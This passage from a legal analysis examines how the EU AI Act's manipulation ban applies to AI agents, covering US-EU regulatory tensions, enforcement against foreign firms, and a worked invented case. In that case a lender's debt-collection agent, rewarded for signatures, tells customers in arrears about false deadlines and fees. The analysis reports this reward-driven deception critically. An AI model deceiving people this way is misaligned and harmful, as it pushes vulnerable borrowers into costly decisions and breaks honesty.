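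American regulators have objected to companies applying European rules to Americans. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might break US consumer law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy foreign governments. His warning shouldn't stop a company from applying the EU's manipulation ban worldwide. For example, removing false deadlines from an AI agent's messages to Americans doesn't deceive them, and the FTC could itself act against such deadlines.

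A company can avoid these conflicts by offering a separate version in each country, but this works better for websites than for agents, which also contact people other than their users. Suppose a company gives its Texan customers a pushier version, and one of them uses it to bargain with a seller in Berlin. The EU's rules may apply because of where the seller is, even though the company chose the version based on the customer's address. To comply, the agent would have to work out where each recipient is and adjust its conduct. It is simpler for the agent to follow the strictest rules on honesty whenever it contacts a stranger.

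The last option is to withhold the product. Meta kept a new AI model out of the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, and its agent Muse had not reached European consumers by early December 2026. Withholding an agent removes the legal risk of selling it in the EU, but people there can still receive messages from agents that run elsewhere. It also deprives Europeans of a product that might have been harmless. The manipulation ban is seldom a good reason to withhold an agent, because the ban is narrow and the provider would have to prevent most of the same conduct under consumer law in other large markets.

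Documents required under one regime can also become evidence under another. Adam's Law will require companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children before releasing it and to publish a safety policy. The largest companies will also have to commission independent audits and publish summaries. An authority in the EU could use the published documents to argue that the provider had foreseen a harm. Companies may respond by keeping them as vague as possible.

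### American objections to EU digital rules

The US government regards much EU digital regulation as an attack on American companies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that target these companies. In a joint trade statement that August, the US and the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but did not agree on which rules those were. Later that month Trump threatened further tariffs and export restrictions against countries that kept rules targeting American companies. The Commission replied that the EU and its member states have a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory.

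The dispute worsened in December 2025, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the United States, among them the former commissioner Thierry Breton, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. The Commission condemned the entry bans and said that its rules apply equally to all companies and that it would respond if necessary to defend its right to make them.

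Most of these complaints concern speech and competition on large platforms, so they have little to do with manipulation by AI agents. But Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in a speech in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive rules could kill the industry. The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules. The Commission presented the delay as simplification, while some critics saw it partly as a concession to Washington. The manipulation ban did not change. It is also one of the easier EU rules to defend to Americans, because deceiving consumers is unlawful in the United States as well.

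The pressure could still affect enforcement. The AI Office will supervise the agents of the largest American companies, and it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade. A national authority that pursues a small software company has no such conflict. If the first decisions under the ban all concern small European companies, people will reasonably ask whether fear of tariffs was the reason.

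### Companies with no office in the EU

An authority may find nobody in the EU to fine over the Dubai investment firm's agent, which persuaded a retired teacher in Porto to buy into a fund. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and most general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU, but foreign deployers and providers of ordinary sales agents don't have to. South Korea's law is stricter in this respect, requiring large foreign AI companies to name a local representative whatever kind of AI they offer.

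The authority's best option is often to pursue someone it can reach more easily. If the American company that supplied the agent also sells it in the EU, the authority responsible for that company can order it to correct the agent and may be able to fine it. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, authorities can also order the removal of online content that offers a dangerous product and, as a last resort, have internet companies block access to the site. These powers apply only when there is a serious risk, and they work best against websites. They do little against an agent that messages people through social media accounts, although the networks can close those accounts if someone reports them.

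A fine is much harder to enforce abroad. Courts in the United States generally don't collect other governments' fines, and treaties on recognising foreign judgments usually cover only civil and commercial matters. For example, Clearview AI is an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total but have struggled to collect. The company has denied that EU law applies to it. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. A fine may still deter a company that hopes to enter the EU market or keeps money there.

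No treaty provides a procedure for enforcing the AI Act's prohibitions abroad, but several legal instruments allow some cooperation. The Act lets authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in 2024, commits its parties to cooperate and exchange information. The convention doesn't oblige one country to search a company's premises or collect a fine for another.

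The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the FTC share evidence with foreign authorities and use its investigative powers on their behalf if they are pursuing deceptive commercial practices or conduct similar to what American consumer law prohibits. An EU authority could ask the FTC to obtain the logs of an AI sales agent run from Ohio. A request would be less likely to succeed in a case about a man whose AI agent pressured his sister, because that isn't commerce. The FTC is free to refuse, and given Ferguson's letters, it might do so if the request looked like the enforcement of European digital policy. An authority would do better to describe the case as consumer fraud. These powers expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them.

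## A worked assessment of one sales agent

In this invented case, an Irish lender with a turnover of €900 million has customers who fall behind on their personal loans. Its programmers use an American company's language model to build an agent that looks up accounts, chats with these customers and signs them up for loan extensions. An extension lowers the monthly payment but raises the total cost. Each time a customer signs, the lender saves the wording of the conversation for the agent to reuse.

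Nobody told the agent to lie, but within weeks it is telling some customers that the offer ends at midnight and others that they will owe a default fee if they refuse, when no such deadline or fee exists.

In a trial, the lender randomly assigns 10,000 customers in arrears to the agent and 10,000 to a fixed script of accurate messages about the same extension. In the agent group, 30% sign the extension, compared with 18% in the script group. In both groups, customers who sign end up €1,400 worse off on average than if they had caught up on the original loan.

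Real systems are close to this example. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes older debt-collection software that could send reminders but not negotiate, and sets out to make language models negotiate. *Everyone is unique* (2026) presents DebtGPT, an agent trained to negotiate with debtors who differ in both behaviour and finances. Its training targets the debtor's experience and long-term recovery of the money, whereas the invented lender rewards only signatures.

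### Who answers for the agent

The lender is both provider and deployer because it developed the agent and uses it. The American company supplied only a model, which the ban doesn't cover.

The ban's first condition is met. The lender tested the agent on real customers who never agreed to take part, so the Act covers the exercise even if it is called a trial.

A national authority would handle the case, because the agent and the model come from unrelated companies. Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a digest for the Irish parliament, that Ireland leaves enforcement to its existing sectoral regulators, with a new central office to coordinate them. President Connolly has since signed the bill, according to the President of Ireland's *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The bill lets the Central Bank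 use its existing sanctions procedure for matters under the AI Act, as The Anglo-Celt's *Smyth welcomes new Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill* reports. The lender would therefore probably face a regulator that already knows its business.

### Whether the lies count as a deceptive technique

An invented deadline is false information that pushes people towards a decision, and the Commission reads the ban as not requiring intent. The lender's best defence is that the false statements were "incidental", like a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

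Suppose an investigator reads conversations until she has found 50 false statements about fees or dates, and 48 of them make signing look more urgent or refusing look more expensive. That pattern suggests that the agent's reward, rather than chance, led to the false statements, and the agent could have looked up the real fees. The lender hadn't tested the agent for lies or read its conversations, so it can't cite precautions in its defence either.

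The second condition is met, then, unless the Court of Justice decides that even deception requires a human purpose.

### What the trial proves

| | Agent | Fixed script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Signed | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Total loss at €1,400 each | €4.2 million | €2.52 million | €1.68 million |

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap because the groups are so large. The 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way, which puts the number of extra signers between roughly 1,080 and 1,320.

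Of the people who met the agent, 3,000 signed, and about 1,800 would have signed with the script too. If the agent put off none of those 1,800, the other 1,200 signers, or 40%, signed because of it. If it put off 300 of them, 1,500 signers, or 50%, signed because of it.

This is strong evidence about the group but weak evidence about any one person in it. If an authority knows only that a nurse signed with the agent, there is a 40% chance that she would have turned the script down. A court asking whether the agent more likely than not changed her decision would have to answer no. It would give the same answer for each of the 3,000 signers, even though the agent almost certainly changed the decisions of more than a thousand of them.

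Details about the nurse can change the probability that the agent caused her to sign. Suppose 1,200 of the agent's customers signed within ten minutes of reading a false deadline, while 360 of the script's customers signed within ten minutes of the offer. If she was one of the 1,200, that probability rises to 70% (840 of 1,200), assuming the agent didn't just hurry people who would have signed the next day anyway.

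### The weakest link

The trial measures the effect of using the agent instead of a script, but the ban concerns the effect of the agent's lies. Some of the 1,200 extra signers may have signed because the conversation was patient and well informed, which is lawful persuasion.

An honest agent could plausibly outperform a fixed script. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, then chatted with a human or an AI that tried to change their minds. The AI was told to persuade by providing information. It moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen laypeople did, and 5.6 points further than laypeople picked through a four-round persuasion tournament. The study measured opinions about policy rather than loan decisions, so it is only indirect evidence for this.

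The missing comparison is with an agent that tries equally hard and tells the truth. The case changes a great deal with its result (assuming again that nobody was put off):

| Customers who would sign with an honest agent | Signers due to the lies | Share of the 3,000 | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, as with the script | 1,200 | 40% | €1.68 million |
| 22% | 800 | 27% | €1.12 million |
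| 26% | 400 | 13% | €560,000 |
| 30% | 0 | 0% | €0 |

The case is weakest on whether the lies changed people's decisions. The agent's logs can set an upper limit. If only 700 of the signers had read a false statement, the lies can't have changed more than 700 decisions. A better estimate may be possible once the lender blocks the agent from inventing deadlines and fees. If the share of people who sign then drops from 30% to 21%, and nothing else has changed, the lies probably accounted for about nine of the 30 percentage points.

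The "reasonably likely" standard makes the gap easier to close, because on the Commission's reading the authority doesn't have to name a victim. Suppose the lender plans to use the agent on 50,000 customers next year, and the lies account for only four of the 12 percentage points. The lies would then lead another 2,000 people to sign, and the authority can act even though nobody can identify them. If the nurse sues for her own €1,400, however, she will usually need evidence about her own case.

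The third condition is probably met, provided the authority can show that the lies caused a substantial share of the sign-ups. If the agent still signed up 30% of customers without lying, the authority should probably drop this part of the case.

### Whether €1,400 is significant

A loss of €1,400 is significant for most of these customers. Someone who has €150 a month left after rent and food would need more than nine months to make it up. But individual losses could vary widely. If half the signers lose €400 and half lose €2,400, the average is still €1,400, but those who lose €400 are much harder to count as victims of significant harm. The authority should therefore ask for the individual figures.

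Lower monthly payments may well have kept some customers from defaulting, as the lender would argue, and for those customers the extension was worth paying for. But the agent offered it to everyone in arrears without checking who needed it. It was rewarded for signatures, so it had no incentive to check. A lender can also foresee that people behind on their loans will struggle to pay a further €1,400. The fourth condition is met for a large part of the group, and the lender has probably breached the ban.

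### Whether arrears bring in Article 5(1)(b)

The Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers people in a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission mainly has in mind lasting situations, such as extreme poverty, but accepts that temporary ones, such as over-indebtedness, may count. A customer in arrears isn't necessarily over-indebted, since she may have missed one payment because she changed banks.

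The agent must also exploit the situation. Every customer in the trial was behind on a loan, but those were the customers the lender needed to contact, and a false deadline works on financially comfortable people too. Where both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect. Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence if the manipulation would work regardless of the vulnerability, while Article 5(1)(b) applies if it targets the vulnerable group.

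The authority could use the agent's logs to decide which provision fits better. If the agent invented fees for 5% of customers who had missed one payment and 25% of those who had missed six, it was singling out the people in the most financial trouble, and Article 5(1)(b) would fit better. If the rates were similar, Article 5(1)(a) remains the right basis. Under Article 5(1)(b), the authority would not have to prove a deceptive technique. It shouldn't expect to impose two fines for the same conduct, because the Commission wants authorities to respect the rule against double punishment.

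### The fine

Seven per cent of €900 million is €63 million. This is more than €35 million, so it is the maximum fine for this lender. It is 37.5 times the amount the extra signers lost.

The actual fine would depend on factors listed in Article 99(7), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. They include the number of people affected, the damage, the company's gains, its precautions, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and whether it reported itself. The lender was careless rather than malicious, which should count in its favour. Repaying customers would also help, but nobody can tell the 1,200 extra signers from the other 1,800, so the lender would have to compensate all 3,000 to be sure of reaching them, at a cost of €4.2 million.

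Suppose a small firm with a turnover of €20 million had run the same trial. For a small or medium-sized enterprise, the maximum fine is the lower of €35 million and 7 per cent of turnover. This firm could therefore be fined at most €1.4 million, which is less than the €1.68 million its extra signers lost. If most of that money went to the firm, it would still profit after paying the maximum fine, unless it also had to repay customers. If the firm belongs to a large group, it probably doesn't qualify for the lower limit, and its maximum fine rises to €35 million.

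### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose every statement the agent makes is true, but it has learned that customers sign more readily late on the night before their rent is due, and it writes to them then. The authority can no longer rely on deception, so it has to argue that the timing is "purposefully manipulative", which raises the dispute over human intent again. It also has to explain how accurate information impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

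Article 5(1)(b) looks more promising here, because it doesn't require that impairment. The Commission doesn't count feelings anyone may have, such as loneliness, as a socio-economic situation, so stress alone wouldn't be enough. But an over-indebted person's panic about the rent comes directly from her economic situation. The effect of timing is also easier to measure than the effect of a lie, since the lender can send the same honest message at random hours. If 28% of recipients sign at night and 22% in the morning, sending the message at night adds 600 signers per 10,000 recipients.

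The evidence changes in a different way if the lender's agent deceived the customer's own agent. Suppose she told her agent to accept an extension only if refusing would cost her more. The extension costs €1,400 and refusing costs nothing, but the lender's agent falsely says that refusing will incur €1,600 in fees, so her agent signs. The authority can replay that exchange with the true figure. If her agent signs in 97 of 100 runs with the false figure and 2 of 100 with the true one, the lie accounts for at least 95 of the 97 signatures, or about 98%. A trial on people is unlikely to show nearly as large a share.

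The weakest part of the authority's case is now the strongest, as long as a court treats her instruction as her own decision. If she had only told her agent to "sort out my loan", the authority would probably lose.

If the agent instead costs a million people €15 each, the total is €15 million, almost nine times the loss in the original case. The ban still probably doesn't apply, because no individual loss is significant. The number of victims and the company's gains can raise a fine under Article 99(7), but only if there is a breach. The authority's best chance would be to look for people to whom losing €15 did significant harm, for instance by making a rent payment bounce. If that happened to one customer in 500, it would have happened to 2,000 people, and a lender that can see its customers' missed payments could have foreseen it. If the authority finds no such customers, this is a case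 for consumer law.

Precautions could clear the lender. Suppose it had tested the agent on 3,000 simulated customers, checked every fee and date against its accounts before a message went out, and read a sample of conversations each week, but the agent still stated a false deadline in ten of the 10,000 conversations because of an odd turn of phrase. Even if all ten customers signed because of it, they would lose about €14,000 in total. If the lender then fixed the fault, the false deadlines would look incidental and the ban would probably not apply.

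Monitoring helps a company only if it acts on what it finds. The trial was a form of monitoring, and somebody should have read the conversations after the jump from 18% to 30%. If the lender saw that result, learned about the lies and kept the agent running, the lender's records would be the best evidence against it.

Finally, suppose the customers live in Texas and the lender runs the agent from Dublin. Osborne Clarke's version of Article 2 covers deployers established in the EU and sets no condition on where their customers live. The lender could object that Article 1 describes the Act's purpose as protection "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". But "in the Union" can also describe the location of the system, and this one is in Dublin, so the ban probably applies.

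American consumer law prohibits the agent's lies, but the Texas law on manipulative AI does not, because nobody aimed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. If the lender had a subsidiary in Houston run the agent, neither the deployer nor the output would be in the EU, so the Irish authority would probably no longer have a case under EU law, even if the agent told the same lies to the same customers.
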